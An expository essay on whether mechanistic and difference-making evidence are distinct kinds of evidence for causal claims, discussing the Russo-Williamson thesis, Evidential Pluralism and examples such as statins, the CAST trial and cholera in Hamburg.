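# Whether mechanistic and difference-making evidence are distinct kinds

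## Two kinds of evidence for one causal claim

Philosophers of science often sort the evidence for a causal claim into two kinds. Difference-making evidence bears on whether the cause makes a difference to the effect, such as whether patients who take a drug fare better than they would have without it. Mechanistic evidence bears on how the cause brings the effect about. The distinction matters most in medicine, where official rankings of evidence put large clinical studies at the top and laboratory physiology near the bottom. It also comes up in economics, in social policy and in research on artificial neural networks, where an experimenter alters a component inside the network and watches the output. Critics doubt that the two kinds of evidence are distinct, because scientists find mechanisms the same way they find out that a drug works, by changing one thing and looking for a change in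 another.

### The terms, on one example

One example of a causal claim is that statins prevent heart attacks. Statins are drugs that lower the amount of cholesterol, a fatty substance, in the blood. A stands for taking a statin, B for having a heart attack within the next ten years, and D for the level of cholesterol in the blood once treatment has begun. "A causes B" means that A changes the chance of B, whether by raising it or, as in this case, by lowering it. The claim is about a population of patients, and it does not settle whether a statin saved one particular man.

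A and B are *associated* if heart attacks are more or less common among people who take the drug than among people who do not, that is, if P(B | A) differs from P(B | not-A). An association is a statistical dependence, whatever its source. Many authors call this "correlation", and Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) explicitly use the word in this broad sense in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*. An association among the patients in a study may be absent from the wider population, especially if the sample is small.

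Associations can mislead badly even in large samples. Doctors mostly give statins to people whose hearts are already at risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 people who take statins have heart disease, compared with 200 of 1,000 people who do not take them. Suppose also that the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 20 to 15 per cent in people with heart disease, and from 5 to 4 per cent in everyone else. Then 120 + 8 = 128 of the people on statins have a heart attack, compared with 40 + 40 = 80 of the others. The people on statins have a higher risk, 12.8 per cent against 8, although the drug lowers the risk for people with and without heart disease.

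Existing heart disease is a *confounder* in this example. A confounder is a variable connected with both A and B that can make them associated when neither causes the other or, as here, make a real effect appear reversed. To avoid this, researchers can compare people with heart disease who take the drug with people with heart disease who don't. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) therefore counts A and B as "appropriately correlated" only if they remain dependent when the potential confounders are held fixed. But researchers cannot hold a confounder fixed if they haven't thought of it.

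A variable can be associated with both A and B without being a confounder. Cholesterol after treatment is associated with both taking the drug and having heart attacks, but it lies on the causal path between them. Comparing only patients with equal cholesterol after treatment would hide whatever part of the drug's benefit comes from its effect on cholesterol. Cholesterol *before* treatment is a confounder, because it affects the risk of heart attack and doctors prescribe the drug based on it.

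An *intervention* is a change to one variable that affects others only through that variable. Assigning statins by lot comes close, because the lot has no connection with the state of anyone's heart. But Clarke and colleagues mention trials in which patients can tell which treatment they are receiving. If a patient who knows she has the real pill also gives up butter, the assignment affects her heart through her diet as well as through the drug. Chance can also make the groups differ, and only an infinitely large trial would remove that possibility.

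A *makes a difference* to B if an intervention that changed A would also change B or its probability. In the invented numbers, statins make a difference to heart attacks by reducing them, even though the raw association is positive.

A *mechanism* consists of the parts, activities and organisation by which A brings about B. Marchionni and Reijula (2018), in *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it*, illustrate this with statins. The liver makes cholesterol in a series of chemical steps, and an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction, carries out one of them. A statin molecule resembles the substance this enzyme normally works on, so it occupies the enzyme's working site and keeps that substance out. The next molecule in the series forms more slowly, the liver makes less cholesterol, the level in the blood falls, and less builds up in the arteries that feed the heart. The parts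 are the drug, the enzyme, the liver and the arteries, and the activities are binding, competing and producing. The organisation is the arrangement that lets one step lead to the next, and it can matter as much as what the parts do. Williamson's extreme example is a chimney, which draws off smoke purely because of how its bricks are arranged.

### Why anyone would ask for both

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that the health sciences rest their causal claims on both difference-making and mechanistic evidence. Later authors named this the Russo-Williamson thesis. As Clarke and colleagues put it, to establish that A causes B in medicine, one normally needs to establish both that A and B are suitably correlated and that some underlying mechanism links them and can account for the difference that A makes to B.

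In that formula, to "establish" a claim, for Williamson, is to meet the standard at which researchers may use it as evidence for further claims, with high confidence that later findings will not overturn it. A doctor may reasonably act on much less if the treatment is cheap and the danger great. Researchers must establish that a correlation and a mechanism exist, but the size of the correlation and the details of the mechanism may remain unknown. The word "normally" allows exceptions. A cause may not raise the probability of its effect if a second cause would have produced the effect anyway, and no process runs from an omission, such as a failure to treat, to its effect.

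The two kinds of evidence are paired because each guards against an error to which the other is prone. Illari illustrates this with two diagrams in the lecture slides *Who's afraid of mechanisms?*. In the first, an unknown common cause produces both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, and finding a mechanism that links the two helps to rule out that the common cause accounts for the whole correlation. In the second, a mechanism runs from cause to effect, but unknown mechanisms mask it by working against it, and finding a correlation helps to rule out such masking.

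Williamson's example of a correlation without a known mechanism is mobile phones and cancer. The largest study, INTERPHONE, found a correlation between the highest call time and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study confirmed it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which assesses what causes cancer, judged that the evidence of a mechanism was weak. It considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and concluded that causation was neither established nor ruled out.

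The opposite error also has a famous case, which Stegenga recounts in *Evidence of effectiveness*. The CAST trial of the 1980s tested drugs for irregular heartbeat in people who had survived a heart attack, and more of the patients on the drugs died than of those not taking them. Steadying the heartbeat ought to have saved lives, since many such patients die in the months after the attack, often because their heart loses its rhythm. A statin could in principle also lower cholesterol as intended while doing harm by some route that nobody had looked for.

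Whether or not the thesis is true, it gives the distinction practical importance, because asking regulators to require a second kind of evidence makes sense only if there is one. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 ranking puts "mechanism-based reasoning" on the lowest of its five levels, below every kind of clinical study. Stegenga contrasts the European Medicines Agency, which bases its approval of new drugs on randomised trials, with IARC, which also considers mechanisms.

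### Two uses of "difference-making"

Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the term "difference-making evidence". Marchionni and Reijula point out that Russo and Williamson use it interchangeably with "statistical evidence", so that an association between A and B counts as difference-making evidence. The philosopher James Woodward uses the term for the relation defined above, in which an ideal intervention on A would change B or its probability. Whether that relation holds doesn't depend on the data. The two uses conflict in the invented statin example, where the raw association runs opposite to the drug's effect.

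From here on, "difference-making" has Woodward's sense, and a bare statistical dependence is an association. On Woodward's account, for A to cause B is for A to make a difference to B under an ideal intervention, so anyone who knew that A made such a difference would need no mechanism to establish the causal claim. Russo and Williamson pair a mechanism with an association that researchers have adjusted for confounders as well as they can. Confusing difference-making with association makes their 2007 pairing look sillier than it is.

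### Three doubts

A case that Clarke and colleagues use to support the thesis also shows why people doubt the distinction. Cholera struck Hamburg in 1892 but nearly spared Altona, the next city down the Elbe, although the river carried Hamburg's sewage there. Altona filtered its water slowly through sand, while Hamburg left its water unfiltered. This association between filtering and escaping cholera did not convince everyone. Robert Koch, who had isolated the cholera bacterium in 1884, proposed that the sand removed it, and bacterial counts before and after filtration supported his proposal. Clarke and colleagues class the comparison of the cities as evidence of correlation and the counts as evidence of a mechanism. Yet the counts also measure a difference that filtration makes, to the number of bacteria rather than the number of deaths.

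Critics have drawn at least three conclusions from cases like this, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

Both kinds of evidence come from the same methods, so the distinction is not one between trials and laboratory work. Williamson's list of sources of evidence of mechanisms includes randomised trials and cohort studies (which follow groups of people over time) alongside test-tube experiments, imaging and autopsy. Marchionni and Reijula discuss the criminological theory that broken windows and other signs of petty crime invite serious crime. One field experiment could test the policy by choosing neighbourhoods at random for a crackdown on petty crime. Another could test the supposed mechanism by distributing the visible signs at random. A statin trial that records cholesterol along with heart attacks supplies both kinds of evidence.

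If this doubt is right, "mechanistic evidence" cannot name a type of study, so it has no proper place in a ranking of study designs. There may still be two things to find out. Clarke and colleagues accept the point about methods but say that their thesis requires evidence of two different things. They rely on Illari's *Mechanistic evidence* (2011), which distinguishes mechanistic evidence as a type of evidence from mechanisms as the object of evidence. The doubt about methods is therefore most serious for those who use the distinction to defend laboratory work as such.

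On the view that a mechanism is a chain of dependencies, mechanistic and difference-making evidence have the same kind of content. Suppose researchers find that statins lower cholesterol and that lowering cholesterol reduces heart attacks. Each finding concerns how one variable would change if another did. Marchionni and Reijula hold that evidence about such a chain is difference-making evidence about its links. On this view, it differs from evidence relating statins to heart attacks only in which variables it relates. The finding that statins lower cholesterol would then be mechanistic evidence for the claim that statins reduce heart attacks, and ordinary difference-making evidence for the claim that they lower cholesterol.

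If this were correct, the two kinds of evidence would differ only in their position along the causal path, and asking for a mechanism would mean asking for more difference-making evidence in finer detail. That could still be sensible. Claveau (2012), in *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences*, argues that a manipulation account of causation makes good sense of collecting both, as an instance of the common strategy of seeking varied evidence. But we would have to give up the idea that mechanisms contribute something no fact about difference-making could supply, such as an unbroken process joining the cause to its effect. Whether they do is a question about mechanisms themselves, which a survey of research methods cannot answer.

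One worry about requiring both kinds of evidence is that the same evidence may be counted twice. Clarke and colleagues allow that a single item can be evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. A well-conducted trial shows a correlation, and if other explanations of that correlation are sufficiently implausible, the trial also gives some reason to believe that a mechanism exists. Stegenga goes further and holds that any statistical evidence that a drug has an effect is some evidence, however slight, of a mechanism linking the two. The nine indicators of causation that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed in 1965 raise the same worry. Clarke and colleagues sort them into indicators of correlation and indicators of a mechanism, and two of the nine, a dose-response gradient and experimental evidence, appear on both lists.

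There is nothing wrong with one observation supporting two conclusions. The error would be to add the two together as if they were independent support for the causal claim. Let H be the claim that statins prevent heart attacks, E the result of a trial, and M a piece of evidence of a mechanism. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the odds on H after both are

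odds(H) × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(M | E, H) / P(M | E, not-H)].

Suppose the trial result, E, is five times as probable if H is true as if it is false, and the prior odds on H are even. The trial then raises the odds to 5 to 1. If M is only the trial result under another description, M is certain given E whether or not H is true, so the factor for M is 1 and the odds stay at 5 to 1. Someone who counts the trial as both difference-making and mechanistic evidence, and so multiplies by five again, wrongly arrives at 25 to 1.

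If the charge held for all evidence of mechanisms, a single good trial would always meet the demand for both kinds of evidence, and the thesis would require nothing that its opponents don't already require. Stegenga similarly notes that if statistical evidence from trials may serve as the evidence of a mechanism, the two positions are methodologically similar. But the last factor need not be 1. An experiment with the enzyme in a dish uses different materials and is open to different mistakes, so it can raise the odds further. Cholesterol readings from the patients in the trial itself are an intermediate case. They are new data, but if randomization happened to put the healthier patients in the statin group, the readings and the heart attack counts may both mislead in the same direction. How much a piece of mechanistic evidence adds therefore depends on which errors it shares with the association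 study, and that has to be worked out separately for each sort of study.

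## What makes evidence mechanistic: method, object or role

Judging how much a piece of mechanistic evidence adds requires knowing which evidence is mechanistic. A study of cholesterol in patients on statins might count as mechanistic because of the method the researchers used, what the result is evidence of, or the part it plays in assessing a particular causal claim. These criteria classify the same studies differently, and some of the dispute over the Russo-Williamson thesis arises because authors had different criteria in mind.

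### Types and objects of evidence

Illari separated the *type* of a piece of evidence from its *object*. The type is the method that produced it, such as a cohort study or a test-tube experiment. The object is the claim it bears on, such as that A and B are correlated or that a mechanism links them. A cohort study can bear on a claim about a mechanism, and a test-tube experiment can bear on a claim about a correlation.

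A trial can reveal part of a mechanism. In *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*, Shan and Williamson give the example of Johnson and Klepinger's randomised trial on monitoring and sanctioning unemployed people. The trial provides evidence on whether tougher job-search requirements make people less likely to return to their old employer, which is one step in the mechanism linking strict benefit rules to the unemployment rate.

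Laboratory work, in turn, can measure a plain association. Fiorentino and Dammann's *Evidence, Illness, and Causation* examines a 2014 laboratory paper on Metrnl, a newly found hormone that makes mice burn more energy. Of the paper's 50 figure panels, 44 are graphs showing that a difference in one variable goes with a difference in another. In one panel, mice that the experimenters had induced to make Metrnl also tended to make more of two inflammatory molecules. A drug trial gives the same sort of result in people.

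If the Russo-Williamson thesis is about types of evidence, nobody may conclude that A causes B without both a population study and something like a laboratory study. The history of childbed fever counts against that requirement, because doctors prevented the disease by disinfecting their hands long before anyone could explain why it worked. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, criticised the thesis on the assumption that it required both types. Shan and Williamson reply that it requires evidence of both objects, and that population studies alone can in principle supply it. Illari had already concluded that the thesis is both true and false, since two weaker versions deserve support and the stronger ones do not.

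Moving from types to objects still leaves some counterexamples. Wilde, a philosopher who works on the thesis, mentions that scientists seem to have established that smoking causes lung cancer on evidence that did not establish a relevant mechanism. A defender has to say that the population studies established that *some* mechanism existed, which is all the thesis requires. But then very good population studies were enough to meet the requirement.

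### Four contrasts that fail

Marchionni and Reijula found four other ways of contrasting mechanistic with statistical evidence in the literature and rejected them all. By statistical evidence they mean evidence of correlations.

One way to distinguish the two kinds of evidence is by method, with difference-making evidence coming from trials and cohort studies and mechanistic evidence from laboratory research and case studies. One objection draws on experiments on the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option one gets by doing nothing, which is why participation in organ donation depends so much on whether citizens must opt in or opt out. The effect has at least three possible explanations: choosing may take effort, people may read the default as a recommendation, or they may weigh what they would lose by leaving it more heavily than what they would gain. A single laboratory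 experiment can provide evidence both that the effect exists and that one of these explanations accounts for it.

Randomised field trials can also study mechanisms. In *Mechanism Experiments and Policy Evaluations*, Ludwig, Kling and Mullainathan (2011) use the term "mechanism experiment" for a broken-windows trial that randomises the visible signs of petty crime instead of the policing. They argue that such experiments can be valuable even if the intervention matches no realistic policy. No city would adopt a policy of breaking windows in randomly chosen streets, but the result would bear on whether the theory behind a police crackdown is right. The trial uses a method that evidence rankings put near the top to study a step in a mechanism.

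Marchionni and Reijula press this point against Clarke and colleagues, who quote Illari with approval yet complain that evidence rankings undervalue evidence of mechanisms. The rankings sort methods, so the complaint seems to assume that evidence of mechanisms comes mainly from low-ranked methods. A weaker version of the complaint holds whether or not "mechanistic evidence" names a kind of study, because a ranking that ignores the question being asked will misplace some experiments. One ranking from the State University of New York, reproduced by Shan and Williamson, puts animal and test-tube research below "ideas, editorials, opinions". Yet an experiment on an enzyme in a dish is good evidence about what a drug does to the enzyme, even though it is poor evidence about how many heart attacks the drug prevents.

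Some authors contrast qualitative with quantitative evidence. On this view, a trial gives the size of an effect, while mechanistic evidence shows how the parts produce it. Waldner gives the example of a car that goes faster when the driver presses the pedal. He explains this by combustion and the relationship between torque and force, rather than by adding more variables between pedal and speed. The example fits the contrast poorly, because the relationship between torque and force is itself quantitative. Marchionni and Reijula answer that even in medicine, researchers often have no direct access to a continuous process and infer the mechanism from patterns of correlation. In social policy, the steps include reasoning, bias and social norms, and it isn't useful to picture these as parts in physical contact.

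Two studies that Shan and Williamson list support this. Weinstein used ethnographic interviews about civil wars to find out how a rebel group's initial resources affect whom it recruits, and how that in turn affects how violent it is. Sewell and colleagues used statistics from a cross-sectional study to find out how family background affects schooling through the influence of parents, teachers and friends. Both studies looked for intermediate steps, though by different methods.

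The contrast between individuals and populations does not separate mechanistic from difference-making evidence either. Statistics can show more than averages, because a researcher who suspects that a treatment affects people differently can divide the population into groups and compare them. Existing knowledge of mechanisms helps to choose the groups. *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde 2018) describes how about 5 per cent of patients who took the HIV drug abacavir had a life-threatening reaction, and doctors thought it impossible to predict which patients would have it. Researchers noticed that the mechanisms of similar drug reactions involved a particular family of immune molecules, and this led them to a gene variant that the affected patients shared. Doctors now screen for it. Associations can also concern one person. In an "n-of-1" study researchers measure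 a single individual repeatedly, and Parkkinen and colleagues class this as a clinical study along with the large trials.

The remaining proposal is that statistical evidence concerns the macro level and mechanistic evidence the micro level. Marchionni and Reijula ask which lower level would be the right one. The mechanism of the default effect might consist of thought processes, but one could also go down to the level of neurons, and the notion of a mechanism doesn't determine where to stop. The steps of a mechanism also need not be at a lower level. Fiorentino and Dammann point out that an antidepressant may make someone happier partly through the uptake of serotonin in her cells and partly through changes in her family, which is a larger unit than the patient.

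None of this undermines the distinction between objects. Marchionni and Reijula rely on it, since the broken-windows trial is a mechanism experiment only because of what it is about.

### Knowledge, reasoning and evidence

People who distrust mechanisms in medicine often have in mind mechanistic knowledge or reasoning rather than evidence of a mechanism. Marchionni and Reijula use *mechanistic knowledge* for what a field already holds about its mechanisms, from well-confirmed theories to mere hypotheses, including the three explanations of the default effect. They use *mechanistic reasoning*, as Howick and his co-authors do, for a chain of inferences from such knowledge to the conclusion that an intervention will produce some outcome. For example, someone might reason that because choosing takes effort, employees will stay in a pension scheme that enrols them automatically. *Evidence of a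 mechanism* concerns which causal path is at work in a particular setting, for instance whether the effort of choosing is what kept these employees in the scheme.

Mechanistic reasoning has a bad record, but Parkkinen and colleagues argue that in many of the failures nobody had evaluated any evidence of the mechanism, and there was little more than a compelling story. For example, doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby on its back seemed more likely to choke on vomit. Parkkinen and colleagues report that clinical studies later traced tens of thousands of avoidable deaths to this advice. They make the same criticism of the reasoning behind the drugs for irregular heartbeat in the CAST trial, since there was little reason to think that suppressing the irregular beats would prevent deaths.

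The reply is convenient, because after any failure a defender of mechanisms can say that the evidence was never properly assessed. Parkkinen and colleagues even add "at least in retrospect" to their judgement of the heart drugs. So the reply needs a test that people could have applied beforehand. Fiorentino and Dammann propose that we must be able to reasonably infer that each step in the proposed path is a real causal relationship, and that the steps must join up without gaps. The case for the heart drugs fails on the step from irregular beats to death. The two were associated, but a badly damaged heart could well produce both, in which case suppressing the beats would not reduce the risk of death. Passing the test would still not guarantee success, because a drug can have effects along paths that nobody has thought of, a weakness that Fiorentino and Dammann call the "missing mechanism possibility".

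It also matters whether the mechanism is already known. Once researchers have established a mechanism, they can cite it in support of a new causal claim, as an engineer can cite how parachutes work. When the mechanism is unknown, they have to find it through correlations and interventions. Early studies of aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds on stored food, found the highest rates of liver cancer in the parts of southern Africa where people probably ate the most aflatoxin, although hepatitis B, another cause of liver cancer, was also most common there. Later work found that in regions of high exposure more than half of the liver tumours had the same mutation at one point in p53, a gene that normally holds tumours back. This finding suggests a step in a mechanism, but it is also a frequency in a population. Critics who say that evidence of mechanisms cannot be separated from statistical evidence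 have their strongest case with mechanisms that researchers are still discovering.

### Evidence about the whole path and about its steps

Fiorentino and Dammann, writing as epidemiologists, think the name "difference-making evidence" causes part of the trouble because "making a difference" sounds so much like causing. They propose "exposure-outcome evidence" instead, meaning evidence from observational studies or trials that an exposure and an outcome are associated, or occur together more often than expected by chance. Causation is one plausible explanation for the association among others. A careful study design makes the other explanations less likely, but on their view the study still directly shows only an association. They also disagree with the thesis itself, because they hold that having both kinds of evidence is often enough to establish a cause but not always necessary.

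Fiorentino and Dammann divide mechanistic evidence into three subtypes. *Entity-based* evidence shows that certain parts exist and how they are arranged. A famous example is Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick used to work out how DNA might copy itself, while warning that their proposed mechanism was speculative. *Association-based* evidence links variables along the supposed path, as the Metrnl graphs do. *Activity-based* evidence shows the parts at work. Their example is a microscope video of an immune cell moving towards a yeast cell and engulfing it, though they add that one should check that the immune cell has not merely slid between the yeast and the lens.

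The association-based subtype supports most of the critics' case. Fiorentino and Dammann say that it is identical to exposure-outcome evidence except that it concerns a single step in a broader causal claim. Whether an association counts as mechanistic or exposure-outcome evidence depends only on the claim someone is interested in. For example, an association between high dietary LDL cholesterol and fatty deposits in the arteries is exposure-outcome evidence that the cholesterol causes the deposits, and mechanistic evidence that the cholesterol causes early death.

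The other two subtypes are harder to treat this way, since an image of a molecule or a video of a cell does not seem to associate one variable with another. But Fiorentino and Dammann regard activity-based evidence as fairly uncommon in the health sciences, and they think entity-based evidence nearly always needs associations alongside it. For most medical research, then, the difference between mechanistic and exposure-outcome evidence is where a study's variables lie on the path from A to B.

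### Roles relative to A and B

Shan and Williamson base their account on this relativity. Evidential Pluralism, their developed form of the Russo-Williamson thesis, has two components. One is *object pluralism*, a more exact version of the familiar demand for both a correlation and a mechanism. Researchers must hold fixed the confounders that seem plausible given current evidence, not every possible confounder. A complex of mechanisms must account for the extent of the correlation, because some mechanisms may work against others and those that produce the effect must operate in enough individuals.

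*Study pluralism* is the view that assessing a causal claim normally requires assessing both the association studies and the mechanistic studies, where available. An association study for A and B measures the two together to test whether they are associated. A mechanistic study for A and B tests for some feature of the mechanisms between them, such as an intermediate variable, a part, an activity or how the parts fit together.

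Both definitions depend on the phrase "for A and B". Shan and Williamson imagine a social programme, A, meant to change some behaviour, B, that is hard to measure. Researchers instead measure whether people intend to behave in the new way, D. If they test whether the programme is associated with the intention, the same study is an association study for A and D and a mechanistic study for A and B. The definitions classify some possible studies of statins as follows.

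| Study | Role for "statins prevent heart attacks" | Role for "statins lower cholesterol" |
|---|---|---|
| Trial that records heart attacks only | Association study | Neither |
| Trial that records cholesterol only | Mechanistic study | Association study |
| Trial that records both | Both | Association study |
| Cohort study of cholesterol and heart attacks among people who take no statins | Mechanistic study | Neither |
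| Experiment with the liver enzyme in a dish | Mechanistic study | Mechanistic study |

One study can play both roles, as the trial that records both outcomes shows. Shan and Williamson think such studies are unusual. Parkkinen and colleagues, who use almost the same definitions, call them "mixed" and reserve the terms "clinical study" and "mechanistic study" for studies that play only one role.

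A study's role does not settle which object it supports. A good enough trial that records only heart attacks can support the claim that a mechanism exists without revealing any of the mechanism's features. Conversely, people who know how a parachute works and have casually seen parachutes used need no randomised trial to conclude that parachutes prevent injuries. So Shan and Williamson avoid the phrase "mechanistic evidence" where they can, because readers may take it to mean either the study or the claim it supports.

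### What the appeal to roles concedes

Shan and Williamson fully accept the critics' view of methods. They say that the distinction between association studies and mechanistic studies does not match any distinction between methods, and that either kind of study can be quantitative or qualitative, large or small. Anyone defending laboratory research must therefore explain, claim by claim, what a given experiment reveals about the path from A to B.

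The remaining distinction is relative, but relative distinctions can be real. Altona is downstream of Hamburg and upstream of the sea, and its position relative to Hamburg mattered to its citizens during the cholera epidemic of 1892. The roles matter because masking and confounding are different errors, and a study that plays only one role usually catches only one of them. Suppose that a drug prevents five heart attacks in every hundred patients by lowering cholesterol, and causes five in every hundred by raising blood pressure. A trial that recorded cholesterol would find that the drug lowers it, and a cohort study would find that people with less cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Both findings would be correct, but the drug would not reduce heart attacks overall. Only a study that measured drug use and heart attacks together would reveal this directly. This argument holds whether the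 evidence comes from a randomised trial, an interview or a laboratory experiment.

Relativity makes it hard to say where the demand for mechanisms ends. If researchers establish the mechanism between statins and heart attacks by showing that statins lower cholesterol, they have relied on another causal claim, which seems to need a mechanism of its own, and so on down to the binding of molecules and beyond. Shan and Williamson can stop the regress, because they require only that some mechanism exist, and they allow association studies to establish this once other explanations have been ruled out. But if association studies can do this for one link in the chain, they may be able to do it for the whole chain. The case for mechanistic studies then depends on association studies seldom being able to rule out other explanations on their own, as Shan and Williamson think. They are probably right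 about observational studies of small effects, but this is less obvious when several large randomised trials agree.

Shan and Williamson (2021), in *Applying Evidential Pluralism to the social sciences*, also answer Marchionni and Reijula. They argue that even if mechanisms reduce to chains of difference-making through intermediate variables, the claim that A and B are correlated still differs from the claim that such a chain links them, and a study that measures A with B still differs from one that measures A with an intermediate variable D. This is correct, but Marchionni and Reijula could accept it without giving anything up, since they too say that the two bodies of evidence differ in which variables they relate. The two sides would sort nearly every study the same way, but they disagree about whether a mechanism is anything more than the chain of dependencies that those studies uncover.

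## Whether mechanisms are only chains of difference-making

The argument that evidence of a mechanism is only more difference-making evidence has three premises:

1. A mechanism linking A to B is a set of causal links, such as a link from A to D and a link from D to B.
2. A causal link is a relation of difference-making. A causes D if an intervention on A would change D or its probability.
3. Evidence of a mechanism is evidence of its links.
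4. So evidence of a mechanism is difference-making evidence about those links.

The first two premises come from Woodward's account of mechanisms. *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward 2002) describes a mechanism as a set of parts whose behaviour follows generalisations that are invariant under intervention. A generalisation is invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes to change its variables. In the statin example, one generalisation relates the amount of the drug in the liver to the speed at which the enzyme works, and it is invariant if it still holds when a researcher doubles the dose. Woodward also requires the parts to be modular, meaning that one could in principle change the behaviour of one part independently of the others. For example, a researcher could disable the enzyme, and the arteries would go on collecting cholesterol from the blood by the same rule as before. Philosophers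 call claims about what would happen under such changes *counterfactuals*.

According to Waskan's *Mechanistic explanation at the limit*, Woodward thinks that people who explain things by mechanisms need counterfactuals to make sense of both the claim that one part of a mechanism acts on another and the causal explanations people give before they know the mechanism. For example, doctors explained the fall in childbed fever by disinfected hands before they knew the mechanism. Psillos (2003), in *A Glimpse of the Secret Connexion*, similarly holds that the counterfactual approach is in one sense more basic than the mechanistic one, although it would benefit from a better understanding of mechanisms.

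In his doctoral thesis, *Causal Reasoning in Economics*, Claveau (2012) describes the mechanism by which smoking causes lung cancer. Inhaled tar destroys the hair-like cilia in the lungs, so mucus traps cancer-producing agents from the smoke. These agents make altered cells more likely, and altered cells can form clusters. At any step in this chain, one can ask what would have happened if someone had changed the previous step. Marchionni and Reijula call their version the componential account, because on their view evidence of a mechanism is difference-making evidence about the components of a causal path.

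The first premise isn't quite right, because a mechanism can include steps at which parts make up a whole rather than cause it. Claveau's own subject, the unemployment rate, is an example. If 5 per cent of workers lose their jobs each month and take a month on average to find another, the rate stays at 5 per cent. If finding a job takes two months, the rate is 10 per cent. A law that slows down hiring therefore raises the rate, but the last step, from people being out of work to the rate, isn't causal. Bob and Jane's unemployment and the rate don't cause each other, because their unemployment is part of what the rate consists of. Here simple arithmetic takes us from the parts to the whole, so the step needs no new kind of evidence. In biology, though, it can take experiments to find out which parts make up a working whole.

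### Production

The second premise is more controversial. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, describe mechanisms as entities and activities (such as binding, pushing and dissolving) organised so that they are "productive of regular changes". On this view, a list of dependencies leaves out how one stage brings about the next. The political scientists Beach and Pedersen, quoted in Ghiara's *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* (2022), similarly complain that a sequence of events shows who did what but not how the events were linked. A list of dependencies supposedly omits *productive continuity*, an unbroken process that joins a cause to its effect over and above any dependence between them.

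The best cases for production are those in which a cause makes no difference to its effect. Ned Hall, a philosopher who distinguishes production from dependence, imagines Suzy throwing a rock that shatters a bottle. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have shattered the bottle with his own rock. Suzy's throw obviously broke the bottle, even though it made no difference to whether the bottle broke.

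Someone who thinks causation is difference-making can reply by pointing to an intermediate event. By the time Suzy's rock is in the air, Billy has decided not to throw. The breaking of the bottle then depends on the flying rock, which depended on Suzy's throw. This reply fails if Billy also throws and his rock arrives a moment too late, because the bottle would have broken even if Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air. Hall suggests comparing the actual process with one in which Billy is absent, where Suzy's throw does make a difference. Dragulinescu (2016) concludes in *Mechanisms and Difference-Making* that dependence and production have to work together in such cases.

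Other cases count against production. Lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, but an unbroken process cannot begin with something absent. Dragulinescu replies that the disease involves plenty of production, such as the formation of defective collagen, a protein that holds tissue together. That is true, but this production happens after the vitamin is missing. He also notes that medical treatment typically works by preventing something that would have done harm. For example, when statins prevent a heart attack, no process runs from the pill to the heart attack, because the heart attack never happens. If causation required such a process, "statins prevent heart attacks" would not be a causal claim.

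Even if activities are real, we need some way to find out about them. Dragulinescu reports an argument about this from Psillos. When water dissolves salt, some philosophers would say that it exercises a capacity, but that capacity is a matter of what water would do to salt if the two came into contact, which is a counterfactual. Others would say that "dissolving" is a name for what regularly happens when salt goes into water. On either view, we learn that water dissolves salt by putting salt in water and seeing what happens.

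Illari has defended a different version of the production view, on which causes are linked to their effects by the transmission of information. Ghiara mentions its counterpart in the health sciences, where biomarkers (measurable biological traces) pick up signals in the process from exposure to disease. For example, the liver turns the mould poison aflatoxin into a reactive compound that attaches to DNA. Researchers measure the resulting products in the blood as a marker of exposure, and in the liver as a marker of early effects. To reconstruct such a process, epidemiologists identify markers of exposure and of early disease, then look for markers that correlate with both. This method may well track a signal, but the evidence for the signal consists of correlations. A marker could also correlate with exposure and disease because exposure causes the marker and the disease by separate routes.

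We also can't tell from productive continuity which parts of a process matter. Marchionni and Reijula give the example of a policy that raises savings by changing the default option. The process by which the policy affects a particular saver includes which bank holds her account and what time of day she hears about the change. Those details belong to the continuous process as much as her belief that the government recommends the new default does. We leave them out of the mechanism because changing them would make no difference to how much she saves.

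These arguments show that evidence of a mechanism usually consists of evidence about what changes what, but it doesn't follow that mechanisms consist only of dependencies. We find out about temperature through its effects on thermometers and other things, but temperature isn't the sum of those effects. Similarly, *Mechanisms and Counterfactuals* (Campaner 2006) denies that mechanisms are parasitic on counterfactuals, but gives counterfactuals an important role in helping us find things out. Anyone who accepts this position has conceded most of what the critics say about *evidence*, since we find the mechanisms through counterfactuals. Marchionni and Reijula say that their account is compatible with different views about what mechanisms are.

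### Links that don't add up

Shan and Williamson avoid the dispute about production because their distinction between the claim of a correlation and the claim of a mechanism holds whatever mechanisms turn out to be. The distinction is not trivial, because knowing about the links in a chain doesn't always tell us about the whole chain, as two invented cases show.

Suppose that A affects B by two paths, one of which goes through D. The sizes of the effects are

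D = 0.8A + u

B = −0.5D + 0.4A + v,

where u and v stand for all the other influences on D and B, and are independent of A and of each other. Raising A by one unit raises D by 0.8. Raising D by one unit, while holding A fixed, lowers B by 0.5. The path through D therefore contributes 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4, and the other path contributes +0.4. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

B = −0.5(0.8A + u) + 0.4A + v = −0.5u + v.

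A has dropped out, so no intervention on A alone would change B. Yet perfect experiments on A and D, and on D and B, would each show an effect. Someone who had done only these two experiments would wrongly conclude that raising A lowers B.

Claveau allows that in such a case A is not a *total* cause of B, because the paths cancel, but can still be a contributing cause. An experimenter who held D fixed would find that A raises B by 0.4 per unit. There is a true difference-making claim for everything that happens in this model, but "A lowers B by way of D" and "A lowers B" are different claims.

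Exact cancellation requires the numbers to match. If the second path were 0.41, the total effect would be 0.01 instead of zero. An exact match would be a strange coincidence in most systems, but some systems work by cancelling disturbances, as bodies do when they keep their temperature steady. Approximate cancellation is also enough to mislead people about the size of an effect.

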